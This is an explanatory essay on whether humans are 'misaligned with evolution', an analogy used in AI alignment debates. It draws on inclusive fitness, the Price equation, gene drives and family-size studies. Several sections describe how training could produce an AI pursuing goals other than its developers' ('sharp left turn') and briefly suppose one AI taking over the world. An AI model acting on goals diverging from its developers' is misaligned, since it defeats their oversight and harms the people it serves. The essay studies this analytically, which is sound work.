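# Are humans misaligned with evolution? Judging a species by its outcomes or by its motives

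## What does it mean to say that humans are misaligned with evolution?

To say that humans are misaligned with evolution is to claim that natural selection favoured one thing and the people it produced pursue another. Selection favoured whatever spread genes over many generations, yet people use contraception, few men take much interest in donating sperm, and hardly anyone plans a life around leaving as many descendants as possible. The word "misaligned" comes from research on artificial intelligence, where alignment means, roughly, getting an AI system to do what people want, or at least to try to. AI researchers became interested in human evolution because it looked like a precedent for their own problem. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what counts as alignment, and people who agree on the facts about contraception and population size still give opposite answers.

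### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection happens wherever organisms vary, they pass some of that variation on to their offspring, and some variants leave more offspring than others. *Thirteen Misunderstandings About Natural Selection* (Al-Shawaf, Zreik and Buss, 2018) compares the process to a sieve. Mutation produces new variants at random, and more of them are harmful than helpful. The sieving is not random, because variants that help their carriers reproduce grow more common and harmful ones disappear. No agent does the selecting and the process involves no foresight, so talk of what evolution "wants" is shorthand at best.

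Fitness is how well a gene or an organism does at leaving copies or descendants in later generations. It is easy to confuse with health or long life, so Al-Shawaf and colleagues offer a thought experiment to show the difference. Gene A keeps its carrier alive to 100 but makes it infertile. Gene B kills its carrier at 25, after it has had several offspring. Gene B is passed on to the next generation, while gene A disappears. Some real animals make a similar trade. For example, a male redback spider that lets his mate eat him fathers twice as many young as a male that she leaves alone.

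Selection fits organisms to conditions that have already existed, not to future ones. The past conditions that shaped human traits are called the ancestral environment. Food was scarce there, and people with a taste for fat and sugar tended to eat better and leave more children, whether or not they knew why. Sweetness was a proxy, which is something an organism wants or responds to that went along with fitness in the ancestral environment. Fast food has become cheap and common too quickly for selection to change our tastes, and the same taste now leads to obesity, type II diabetes and heart disease.

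### Why relatives count

Natural selection favours reproduction, but counting only an organism's own offspring doesn't explain why some animals, such as worker honeybees, exist. A worker has no young and instead gathers pollen to feed her mother's larvae.

In 1964, the biologist Bill Hamilton gave the standard answer to how fitness should be measured. A gene can spread through the bodies of relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it, so the measure has to include them. Inclusive genetic fitness (often just "inclusive fitness", or IGF) is fitness that also counts an organism's effect on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Rubin, in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024), gives the example of two neighbours who help each other. One has three young, but would have had two without the other's help, and its own help lets the other produce one extra. Its inclusive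 fitness is the two it would have had without help, plus the neighbour's extra one multiplied by their relatedness, *r*. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so the total is 2.5.

Relatedness here depends on whether help reaches carriers of a gene more often than it would if given to random members of the population. As Rubin stresses, it isn't simply the chance that two animals share a gene, because a gene that everyone carries gives no reason to favour a brother over a stranger.

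From this comes Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a helpful trait when

*rb* > *c*

where *b* is the gain to the relative's reproduction and *c* is the cost to the helper's own. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had joked that he would lay down his life for "two brothers or eight cousins", and the numbers in the joke are the break-even points: two brothers at 1/2 each, or eight cousins at 1/8 each, add up to one Haldane.

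For example, male wild turkeys often court females in teams of two to four, and only the dominant male in a team mates. *Kin selection and cooperative courtship in wild turkeys* (Krakauer, 2005) used genetic measures of relatedness and paternity to find out why the others help. *Featured paper* (2012), a post on the blog Tough Little Birds, goes through the arithmetic. Teammates were related by about 1/2, as brothers would be. Dominant males fathered on average 6.1 more chicks than males who courted alone. Males who courted alone averaged 0.9 chicks, which is what a helper gives up. So *rb* is 1/2 × 6.1, or 3.05, well above *c*, which is 0.9, and a helper passes on more of his genes by helping than by courting alone. (This credits a single helper with all 6.1 chicks. If three helpers split the credit, *rb* for each is about 1.02, only slightly more than 0.9.) An unrelated helper, with *r*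 at zero, would give up the 0.9 chicks and get nothing in return.

The turkeys show that childlessness alone does not prove failure. A childless woman whose help lets her sister raise three children who would otherwise have died does more for her genes than she would by having one child of her own.

Biologists argue about how far the concept of inclusive fitness holds. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, points out that it requires the effects of different animals on one another to simply add together, which is at best approximately true in real populations. But he also reports that theorists who follow Hamilton treat inclusive fitness as the "design objective" of social adaptation, the purpose of cooperating and competing. That is why writers on AI picked it as the target that humans supposedly miss. Their argument would hold even if the definition were quite imprecise,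 since the people they have in mind aren't aiming at any version of it.

### The comparison with training an AI

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a huge mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a score for how good its outputs are. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers to improve the score. The result might be an agent with the goals the developers intended, or one with different goals that happened to score equally well during training, and the developers cannot tell which from the score alone.

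Natural selection and AI training both keep what does well on some measure X, but what they produce may pursue a different goal, Y. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a written dialogue between Jacob Cannell and a critic of his views, the critic describes the worry as a process "selecting really hard for X" that produces an optimizer trying to do Y. Nothing looks wrong as long as pursuing Y also does well on X.

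Two essays from 2022, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and one by Nate Soares, made humans a standard example of misalignment. Both men worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) starts with apes, which ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They could not have done either for the sake of their genes, because they could not reason about genetic fitness. Humans gained that ability but kept the old motives, and they used their new intelligence to satisfy those motives, for example by inventing condoms.

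Soares expects something similar in AI, which he calls the "sharp left turn". At some point a system will become able to do impressive things far outside the conditions of its training, much as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineers. Its abilities will carry over to the new conditions, but the good behaviour that training produced under the old conditions will not.

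Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gives a reason to expect human wants to diverge from fitness. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which tend to correct it whatever the creature wants, but nothing comparable corrects a goal. If wanting sex and wanting descendants lead to the same behaviour in the ancestral environment, selection cannot favour one over the other. On his rough chronology, farming arrived some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff, and even then the link between human wants and fitness did not break immediately. Contraception came later, in a burst of technology that was very fast compared with selection, so an observer who checked on humans at almost any earlier date would have seen little sign of a problem.

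Humans aligned with evolution would resemble the agents Yudkowsky imagines in an older essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, who care only about inclusive genetic fitness. Few real people are like this. Such agents would have sex only to reproduce. They would eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and they would give up candy as soon as it hindered reproduction.

The argument is that selection optimized human ancestors for fitness but produced people who do not aim at it, so training an AI for a goal may not produce an AI that has the goal. Yudkowsky relies on humans being the only observed case of an optimizing process producing a general intelligence. One case is enough to show that such a mismatch can happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it will. That depends on how closely training resembles selection, which is disputed. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left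 Turn" discourse*, reviews the debate and concludes that human evolution is not a great analogy for building advanced AI, though the analogy he prefers also leaves him with worries.

Soares later separated the claim about people from the claim about machines, and a reader can accept the first while doubting the second. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he hopes it is uncontroversial that people do not literally optimize for fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. He considers it more contentious to claim that an AI that valued goodness only in the way people value fitness would not make for a particularly good future.

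### The same facts under four tests

There are billions of humans, far more than there are of any other great ape. Selection therefore produced the reproductive success it favors, and Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023) counts human evolution as a success for alignment.

The disagreement over facts is small, even though this sounds like a flat contradiction of Yudkowsky and Soares. In the dialogue, Cannell grants that individual humans don't optimize mentally for fitness. He finds this "true but uninteresting", because selection never makes every individual a success, and in many species only a tiny fraction breed at all. His critic grants that there are billions of humans, but attributes this to technology. People invent things for their own reasons, the inventions make humanity powerful, and for now there is more human DNA as a result. They differ a little over how many people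 pursue fitness hard; Cannell says some plainly do, and the critic says very few. A precise count would not settle the argument, because Cannell is looking at how much the species has reproduced, while his critic is looking at what people are trying to do.

Outcomes and motives are two possible tests of whether humans are misaligned with evolution, and there are at least two more. The example of an ordinary couple shows how the tests differ. The couple meet at 25, use contraception for seven years, then stop and have two children. They decide that two is enough, although they could afford four.

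The outcome standard measures a species by how much it reproduces, whatever its members think or want. The couple have two children, roughly enough to replace themselves. Their years of contraception matter only insofar as they reduced the number of children the couple had. Whether two is a good result depends on whether it is compared with none or with four. Anyone applying this standard would soon consider the whole population rather than just the couple.

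The motivation standard judges a species by what its members want, so the number of children the couple has doesn't determine whether they are aligned. Suppose they had their two children because they like children, and stopped because they also like sleep and having some money. By this standard they are misaligned, and they would be just as misaligned if they had six with the same motives. An infertile couple who longed to spread their genes as widely as possible would be aligned.

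The off-distribution standard concerns how members of a species act in conditions unlike those in which they were selected. (In machine learning, the "distribution" is the range of situations a system meets in training.) Reliable contraception is such a condition. A couple might use the pill for seven years, then stop in order to have children. In the ancestral environment, the same couple with the same desires would probably have had a baby fairly soon, because sex led to babies and they had few ways to prevent it. Their seven years without a baby count against alignment. But a fair use of the standard also has to count their decision to stop taking the pill, because it shows that something in them still led to descendants when sex alone no longer did.

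The reflection standard, the last of these, judges people by what they would endorse after informed thought. If the couple learned that they are fond of sex and babies because such fondness once spread genes, they might decide that spreading genes was the point all along and try for a third child, or they might equally find the fact interesting and change nothing. Soares expects most people to change nothing. He observes that clever humans are keen to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to swap their enjoyment of a good meal for calculations about fitness. If the couple would refuse a drug that made them care about gene copies for their own sake, they are misaligned by this standard, however glad they are to have their two children.

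## What would a species have to be aligned with?

All four standards compare people with whatever natural selection favours. "Spreading genes" is usually an adequate description of that, but a gene can sometimes spread without the species growing. It also matters whether we are judging one person or humanity as a whole, since many people die childless in a species that is doing well.

Jacob Cannell wrote in *Evolution Solved Alignment* that evolution's measure of success is something like the number of copies of human genes. A critic who posts as TsviBT replied that evolution doesn't optimize for gene count, and only promotes genes that grow more common relative to others in the population. Cannell thought this was a nitpick, because humans do well on any measure he considers reasonable. But a species can succeed by one of these measures and fail by the other, and only relative frequency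 describes what selection does from one generation to the next.

### A bigger share or a bigger number?

A gene's relative frequency is the share of the population that carries it. Suppose 30 animals out of 100 carry a gene, and a disease kills half the carriers and half of the other animals. There are now half as many copies of the gene, but its frequency is still 30%, so selection has neither favored nor disfavored it.

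The Price equation makes this precise. George Price, a former chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published it in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, argues that its main use is to define selection, and that it can't by itself predict what a population will do. In its simplest form it is

change in mean trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean *w*

Here *z* is the trait's numerical value and *w* is the number of offspring an animal leaves. Their covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if animals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Frank (2018) notes in *The Price Equation Program* that this short version holds if offspring inherit their parents' trait values unchanged. The full equation adds a transmission term for any systematic difference between parents and their offspring.

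Only relative success counts, because the covariance is divided by mean *w*. If every animal left ten times as many offspring, the covariance and the mean would both be ten times as large, so the average trait would change by the same amount. The same cancellation happens in a population that is dying out.

TsviBT's thought experiment shows where this can lead. (It also involves a gene A, which has nothing to do with the long-life gene A in the earlier example.) Carriers of this gene reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of it in the species makes everyone, carrier or not, reproduce slightly less. To put numbers on it, take a species that reproduces asexually, and let *p* be the fraction of animals that carry A. The average number of offspring is

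non-carriers: 1.10 × (1 − 0.2*p*)

carriers: 1.155 × (1 − 0.2*p*)

The bracket is the factor by which A's harm reduces the number of young each animal leaves. While A is rare, the bracket is close to 1, so the average animal leaves about 1.10 young and the population grows by 10% a generation. As A spreads, the bracket shrinks equally for both groups, so carriers still leave 5% more young than non-carriers (1.155 is 5% more than 1.10). The odds of carrying A (carriers divided by non-carriers) therefore rise by 5% every generation, however badly the species is doing. For A to go from 1% of the population to 99%, the odds have to grow from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 190 generations at 5% a generation.

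The Price equation gives the same answer for any single generation. If carriers are scored as *z* = 1 and non-carriers as *z* = 0, the mean trait is A's frequency. When half the animals carry A, carriers leave about 1.04 young and non-carriers 0.99. Dividing the covariance between *z* and number of young (0.0124) by the mean number of young (1.015) gives a rise of 0.0122 in A's frequency, from 50% to about 51.2%.

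Meanwhile, the average number of young is falling. It drops below 1 when A reaches about 58%, roughly 100 generations in, and the population starts to shrink. About ten generations later, even the carriers fail to replace themselves, so the number of copies of A falls too, although its share is still rising. Once everyone carries A, the average is 0.92 and the population halves about every nine generations. This is a complete success by relative frequency but a disaster by population size or the total number of gene copies.

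Gardner points out that selection occurs even among lineages that are all growing exponentially, provided they grow at different rates. In the example, A's share of the population rises from the start, while the population is still growing rapidly. TsviBT was therefore wrong to think that the example depends on a species having filled its habitat, so that one animal's gain is another's loss.

Researchers have watched a gene spread through a population and destroy it. In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression* (2018), Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues engineered malaria mosquitoes with a gene drive, a stretch of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner. Mosquitoes with one copy passed it to more than 95% of their young, instead of the usual half. Females with two copies were sterile. The team put 600 mosquitoes, including 150 males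 with one copy, in each of two cages. Every mosquito carried the drive by the seventh generation in one cage and by the eleventh in the other, and neither cage produced eggs a generation later. The same drive wiped out populations in large indoor cages within a year, according to *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages* (2021).

A gene drive isn't an exact example of gene A, because it spreads by biasing its own inheritance rather than by giving its carriers more young. (In the full Price equation, it works through the transmission term.) Nature may offer closer cases. Biologists call it "evolutionary suicide" when selection drives a species extinct, and *Approaches to Macroevolution* (2017) lists large bodies in mammals and self-fertilization in plants among the traits that selection may favour even though they raise the risk of extinction. It is unclear how often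 species die out this way. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores* (2019) notes that evolutionary suicide occurs in many ecological models but that few researchers have looked for it in real populations.

Selection can also do milder damage. *Causes of maladaptation* (2019) describes how it can favour individuals that consume more, which degrades the environment for all of them. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023) uses an example from a textbook, in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade out their neighbours. Trunks spread until every plant has one. By then the plants shade each other and put so much energy into wood that they bear less fruit than the bushes did.

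One commenter on Cannell's post took such cases as a reason to reject relative frequency, because a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while reaching 100% frequency would get a perfect score. The commenter is right about the score, and it is odd to call that success, but selection can produce this outcome. Anyone who prefers population size as the target has to accept that selection doesn't reliably promote it.

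### Traits, molecules and mere existence

There is also some confusion about what to count. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from January 2026, points out that "gene" has two meanings. A molecular gene is a stretch of DNA, while a Mendelian gene is the unit of heredity that passes a trait from parent to child. Selection acts on Mendelian genes, and an animal that leaves no young passes none on, however much DNA it contains. If selection favoured making as many DNA molecules as possible, animals would stockpile them, since each cell could hold a few spare copies of the genome using very few extra resources. Cells don't do this, and human red blood cells even eject their nuclei.

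Some writers grant that people care about their families, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but doubt that anyone cares about genes. The post answers that passing on genes amounts to passing on traits. A woman who wants children who take after her wants something that selection favours, even if she has never heard of DNA. This seems right, and it means that people aren't misaligned merely because they don't care about a molecule. But it doesn't show that they care *enough* about passing on their traits. Wanting two children who take after you is very different from wanting as many as you can have, and the post concedes that most people probably don't want to maximize their fitness.

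Even "traits, whatever carries them" doesn't fully specify the target. Another commenter on Cannell's post observed that evolutionary history fits several targets equally well: copies of DNA molecules, copies of DNA that include accurate computer simulations, or copies of anything that does the same job as DNA. So far these have all increased and decreased together, so we can't tell from the past which one selection was "really" promoting. They would diverge if, say, people moved their minds onto computers. We would have to choose a target before we could call that outcome a triumph or a catastrophe for evolution.

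Katja Grace, who writes about the risks of AI, argues that natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist. That includes genes that help animals breed, ideas that stick in the mind, tools that are easy to copy, and the rocks at the bottom of a mountain. On this view, people are surprisingly well aligned with natural selection despite their small families, because humanity might last for an extremely long time and spread to other galaxies. Grace also sees a large risk that humans will destroy themselves first.

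Nothing in the Price equation corresponds to total existence, and a gene can spread whether or not its species lasts. Survival is also useful for almost any purpose. A species that cared only about composing music would still want to stay alive, and would probably want more room and energy for composing, so its long future would tell us very little about whether it shared selection's supposed aim. Even a rock can last a long time, so lasting isn't much evidence of alignment.

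### One person or the whole species?

In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TsviBT suggests that part of the disagreement comes from two ambiguous words. "Evolution" could mean the general tendency of things that copy themselves to become common, or it could mean the lineage of selection that led to humans. "Humans" could mean individual people or humanity as a whole. TsviBT thinks that the original argument is about individual people and the human lineage, and that Cannell is defending the claim that humanity as a whole is aligned with the general tendency.

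The best reason to judge individuals is that most selection happens among them. *The Meaning of Death* (2011), a paper on why some single-celled parasites kill themselves, gives the standard view that natural selection adapts individuals and only in exceptional circumstances adapts groups. Competition within a group usually undoes the gains from cooperation. Gardner recounts that biologists in the early twentieth century routinely explained traits as being for the good of the species, and only recognized in the middle decades how often an individual's interests conflict with those of its group.

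A species can't score well or badly on relative fitness, because relative fitness is an animal's success divided by the population's average, so it averages exactly 1 across the whole population. Sotala made a similar point in a comment on another post, arguing that biologists normally assign fitness to variants within a species, so it doesn't quite make sense to ask how fit the species itself is.

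Grading a species requires comparing it with something outside it, and which species wins depends on the measure. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024), by the blogger tailcalled, compares several. The winner by number of individuals is *Pelagibacter communis*, a very simple ocean bacterium with about 10^28 members. The winners are probably trees by weight, and algae and grasses by energy flow. Humans win on none of these measures. A commenter proposed "energy controlled", which includes the energy used by power stations and car engines. Humans win easily on that measure, though it seems to have been designed to favor them.

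Cannell argues for judging the species as a whole because individual failures are a normal part of selection. He says a population could be perfectly aligned even if nearly every member were almost completely misaligned. This is possible because errors can cancel in the average, as when some people want far too many children and others far too few. He also compares a species to a large corporation, which still pursues profit even though most of its innovation may come from rivalry between people inside it.

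Selection between species also has some effect. A species that fills up with genes like A may die out, and Cannell thinks this larger-scale pressure explains why genomes have defences against genes that spread at their host's expense. The Price equation can accommodate this because it splits total selection into a part between groups and a part within them. Gardner stresses that the mathematics gives no reason to expect either part to dominate, so how much each contributed to the human brain is an empirical question. TsviBT says selection within the species contributed overwhelmingly more. Cannell doesn't really dispute this, but says it has no bearing on whether the species succeeded.

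Judging the whole species is attractive for the comparison with AI, because people might be able to live with some badly behaved systems if AI as a whole served them well. Cannell admits that this depends on there being many systems. If the first AI past some threshold took over the world by itself, he writes, the situation would be more like one medieval person suddenly acquiring powerful magic, and averaging across systems would not help.

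Cannell's claim about overall results is reasonable, but it requires judging the species by a target that a species can meet, such as population size or survival, and selection promotes those only some of the time. If we judge individuals instead, we can use the target that selection does promote. A question about wants also has to be about individuals, because a species doesn't want anything.

### Can anyone be misaligned with a process that has no goals?

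Evolution isn't a person and has no goals, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects, so it may seem meaningless to ask whether a species shares them. But the post also suggests treating fitness as the equivalent of a loss function, the score that a training procedure is designed to reduce. The argument then needs only a score as its target, not a goal that someone holds.

Sotala argues that fitness isn't that kind of score either. He imagines breeding 100 moths for pale wings, where one gene has a pale version and a dark version. Thirty-six moths have two pale copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies. He breeds all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. The pale version rises from 60% to 67.5% of all copies. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sex cells, the pale version's fitness is 45 and the dark version's is 32.5.

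The breeder was selecting moths for paleness rather than fitness, and the fitness figures measure how strongly he favoured it. The calculation is the same if hungry birds do the selecting. The birds' choices also change with the surroundings. England's peppered moths were mostly pale, then dark ones took over in cities blackened by soot, and pale ones came back when the air got cleaner. Some bacteria go through a repeating cycle, gaining a toxin and its antidote while rivals are vulnerable and losing both once there are no vulnerable rivals left to kill.

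On Sotala's account, evolution never optimized humans for one thing called fitness. It favoured many particular traits at different times, including caring for children and, in some circumstances, sexual jealousy. To judge whether people are still aligned with what selection favoured, we should check whether they still have those traits, and he thinks they mostly do.

In the most careful reply, a commenter accepts the biology but rejects the comparison with breeding. A breeder's choice of colour determines which moths are fit, whereas in the wild, soot determines which moths survive, and the population's colour follows from that. The favoured colour changes between pale and dark, but surviving and reproducing always matter, so they are more plausibly the target than either colour. The commenter draws a comparison with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A tactic might work early in training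 and fail once opponents learn to counter it, but the program's goal is always to win. Sotala replies that AlphaGo's training consistently pushed it towards winning, whereas selection never shaped the human mind around the single aim of having surviving offspring.

Part of this dispute is about the word "target". Gardner separates the "character under selection", such as wing colour, from the "target of selection", which he defines as fitness. What Sotala calls the target is Gardner's character. Sotala is right that selection works through particular traits and that we should expect a mind full of those traits, with no general wish for fitness. But this is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares were already saying. In the same exchange, Sotala accepts the weaker form of their argument, that a motive can persist after its effects have changed. He objects to the stronger form, that people now do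 things completely disconnected from what selection favoured and that we should expect an AI to stray equally far.

TsviBT began the dialogue defending the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, but had rephrased it by the end. Evolution optimizes in the sense that it produces very unusual arrangements of matter, as does a program that searches for fast chip layouts. But neither has goals for the rest of the world or the distant future. People do have such goals, for example a flourishing civilization, and they would like an AI to share goals of that kind.

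TsviBT distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. Selection-misalignment occurs when a process selects for X and produces an agent that pursues something else. Values-misalignment occurs when an agent makes a second agent whose goals conflict with its own. Humans can be selection-misaligned with evolution but not values-misaligned with it, because evolution isn't an agent and has no values. An AI could be misaligned in both ways, since it might pursue something other than what its training rewarded, and its goals might also conflict with those of the people who built it.

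Cannell argues that evolution does have a utility function (a ranking of outcomes from better to worse). He defines an optimization process as anything that uses energy to push a population of replicators in a consistent direction, and says that direction is its utility function. He suggests one could detect it with a simulation detailed enough to predict the fitness of any genome. Such a simulation would let one greatly compress a record of all the DNA that has ever existed, which would be impossible if the sequences were random. The compression would be evidence that some process had pushed the sequences in a consistent direction.

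This is a good argument that selection has a direction, which is all that selection-misalignment requires, but it is a weaker defence of counting people. Cannell's simulation would predict fitness in the current environment, where a carrier of gene A always does 5% better than its neighbour, even as the species disappears. A process can push steadily towards gene A without preferring a larger population or any other outcome.

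## Are humans misaligned if judged by how much they reproduce?

Humans look like a great success if judged by how much they reproduce. In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, Cannell accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy", which means criticising one detail of a design, such as people's willingness to use condoms, without noticing how well the whole design performs.

He gives the reasoning most fully in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. Let E be a measure of how well the world scores on human fitness, and let B be a measure of how well it satisfies human brains, which want comfort, status, children and much else. For about the last 10,000 years, people have changed the world mostly to suit B. They cleared forests and built cities for their own reasons, with little thought for their genes. Cannell's argument then has two lines:

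world now = the old world, optimized for B

E(world now) = large

If B and E conflicted badly, thousands of years of optimizing for B should have left a world that scores poorly on E. Cannell admits that nobody can measure the gap between B and E directly, because B is complicated and differs from person to person. But he thinks the world's high score on E limits how large the gap can be, and concludes that any misalignment was "small in net impact".

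This argument is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on a theory of how people's minds work, but it still requires a way to decide what counts as a large score.

### How large is the success?

Cannell scores humans against the other great apes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he says, humans score more than 10,000. He doesn't give the populations behind this figure. The UN projected a world population of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), so Cannell is right if a typical great ape species has fewer than 830,000 members.

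Humans far outnumber every other species of great ape. Survey estimates put western gorillas at a little over 300,000 and chimpanzees at between 170,000 and 300,000. The rarest great ape, the Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra, numbers fewer than 800. Humans outnumber western gorillas by more than 25,000 to one and Tapanuli orangutans by about ten million to one.

The comparison slightly overstates humans' reproductive success, because people have reduced the other apes' numbers by hunting them and cutting down their forests. But even if a typical ape species would number a million in a world without people, the ratio would still be 8,300, just short of four orders of magnitude.

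A comparison with earlier humans fits Cannell's argument better, since his claim is about what brains did over 10,000 years. Estimates of the population at the start of farming are rough, but 5 million is a common one. Since then the population has grown by a factor of about 1,660, to 8.3 billion, which is just under 2% per generation over 400 generations of 25 years each. At that rate, the average couple had only about 2.04 children who survived to become parents, when two would have kept the population constant. So the population could become huge even though people, on average, barely did more than replace themselves.

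Most of the growth has come since 1800, when there were about a billion people, but births per woman have fallen steeply during the later part of that period. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the global rate at 2.25 live births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. More than half of all countries and areas are below 2.1, the usual figure for replacing a population, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, a summary of the UN's projections. The UN expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to about 10.2 billion by the end of the century.

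Newer estimates are lower. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that humanity had probably dropped below replacement fertility that year for the first time in history, according to the news report *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026). The replacement level for the whole world is slightly above 2.1 children per woman, because in poorer countries more girls die before they can have children. The population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement, because so many people are still young enough to become parents.

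More people are alive than ever before, but they are probably reproducing at the lowest rate ever. Someone who judges humans by outcomes has to choose between these two measures or explain how to combine them.

### What score counts as a pass?

Cannell sets a low standard for success. He tells a commenter on his post that he means avoiding extinction or near-extinction. A future with a few million people would still be a partial success. Humans easily meet this standard, and they also meet the higher one of doing better than a typical ape.

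Humans reproduce far less than they could. Suppose that every couple from now on raised four children who survived to have four of their own. The population would double each generation and pass 60 billion in three generations, or around the end of the century. The UN's projection for 2100 is about 15% of that. Nobody knows whether the Earth could feed 60 billion people, so the true maximum may be much lower, but hardly anyone is trying to reach it. TsviBT argues in the dialogue that the relevant comparison is with how much fitness modern people could get if they were anything like fitness maximizers.

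Cannell and the commenter argued about a similar gap. The commenter imagined that humans succeed in aligning a superintelligent AI with themselves, guessed that the resulting future would contain about 1% of what evolution could have got out of it, and called that a failure on evolution's part. Cannell replied that people don't normally call something a failure just because it falls below 1% of the maximum. For example, the richest people have about $100 billion, only 0.1% of the $100 trillion that might be the most anyone could own, but it would be strange to call them failures at being rich. He also pointed out that the warnings he is answering are that AI will kill everyone, not that it will merely keep people from getting more than 1% of the best possible future.

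Cannell is right that humans are, so far, a clear counterexample to the warning that a powerful new optimizer always wipes out whatever the old process was promoting. But this doesn't show that the misalignment was small. A trustee could invest an inheritance, steal 99% of the gains, and still make the heir rich by handing over a thousand times the original sum. To find out how much the trustee took, we have to compare what the heir received with what the investments earned, not with what a typical heir receives.

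Another commenter, who drew a diagram of the disagreement, said that the two sides emphasise different points and that both are true. Cannell emphasises that misalignment could be much worse, for example if nobody cared about having biological children, while the commenter emphasises that it could be much milder, for example if men spent their life savings on the privilege of donating sperm.

What we can learn about AI from the human case also depends on the choice of bar. Humans pass the low bars, which may give some comfort to people who would be content with an AI that leaves humanity alive and prosperous. But humans don't spread their genes nearly as much as they could, so the comfort doesn't extend to people who want an AI to do almost as much good as it can.

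### Do small families pay off later?

Small families might be defensible even by the strictest standard. A couple with two children can spend more on each than a couple with six. If the two grow up healthier, richer and more attractive as partners, they might have so many children themselves that the smaller family ends up with more descendants than the larger one, even if the parents never had that in mind.

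If the theory is right, people with a moderate number of children should have the most grandchildren or later descendants, and people with very many children should have fewer. Researchers can test this prediction, which is quite demanding. For a family with two children to produce as many grandchildren as a family with six, each of the two must have, on average, three times as many children as each of the six.

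In a 1995 study based on interviews with about 7,100 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested whether men have the number of children that gives them the most grandchildren. Kaplan and Jane Lancaster summarise the result in a chapter of the National Research Council's *Offspring* (2003). Men with the most children, more than 12, had the most grandchildren, but the most common number of children was two. Children from large families got less education and earned less, but earning less didn't lead them to have fewer children, so it didn't reduce their parents' number of grandchildren.

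Counting only as far as grandchildren might miss some effects of wealth, since its advantages could build up over several generations. In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) started with babies born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants up to the end of 2009. Very few people were lost from the study, leaving 13,672 to analyse. The researchers considered their sample better than those in earlier research on modern populations, which had relied on groups such as men approached at service stations.

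By 2009 some branches of a family had produced great-grandchildren and others hadn't, so counting descendants would have favoured families that had children young. Goodman and colleagues instead estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given their age, sex and existing children. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original baby, which is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild and 1/8 for a great-grandchild, and added up the results. For example, a great-granddaughter who could expect 1.6 more children would add 0.2 to the total.

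Small families brought worldly success. People who grew up in families with one or two children got school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The benefits were largest in families that were already well off, and small benefits remained even among the great-grandchildren of the couple who had kept their family small.

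Small families did not also bring reproductive success. Their descendants were no more likely to survive childhood or marry in the later generations, and they didn't have more children. When Goodman and colleagues plotted the number of children the babies eventually had against their long-term fitness, they got an essentially straight line that kept rising even for the largest families. The best number of children for long-term fitness was therefore far above the actual average of 1.7.

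Number of children and long-term fitness had a correlation of 0.84. Some correlation was inevitable, since a person with no children has no grandchildren. The relationship was also linear, which is better evidence against the long-game theory because that theory predicts a curve.

Neither study was an experiment, and people who have many children may differ from those who have few. The same chapter by Kaplan and Lancaster describes this problem in research on birth spacing, where healthier women can have babies closer together and also keep more of them alive, which hides the harm of close spacing. The Swedes with large families may also have been unusually healthy or unusually good at raising children, so an average person who decided to have eight might do less well than the line suggests. The Swedish measure also leaves out any help people gave to their siblings' children, which inclusive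 fitness would count. The cohort came from one part of one country with a strong welfare state.

Even so, these problems would have to be very large for an average of 1.7 children to maximize fitness. The Uppsala parents who kept their families small had children who did well, which is what many parents say they want, but they didn't have more descendants.

### Should biologists count children at all?

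Evolutionary scientists were arguing about modern family size long before anyone compared people with AI. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, called modern family size the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains social behaviour by natural selection. He took the field's basic assumption to be that individuals use favourable conditions to increase their share of the next generation's genes, yet in modern cities the people with the most wealth and success tended to have the fewest children. The pattern reversed only for people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising, and Vining complained that sociobiologists most often cited these people.

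Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those with more education had fewer children. According to Kaplan and Lancaster's chapter, women who had left high school early had 2.77 children on average, compared with 2.22 for high school graduates, 1.95 for women with bachelor's degrees and 1.43 for women with graduate degrees. In pre-industrial societies, by contrast, richer and more powerful people consistently had more children.

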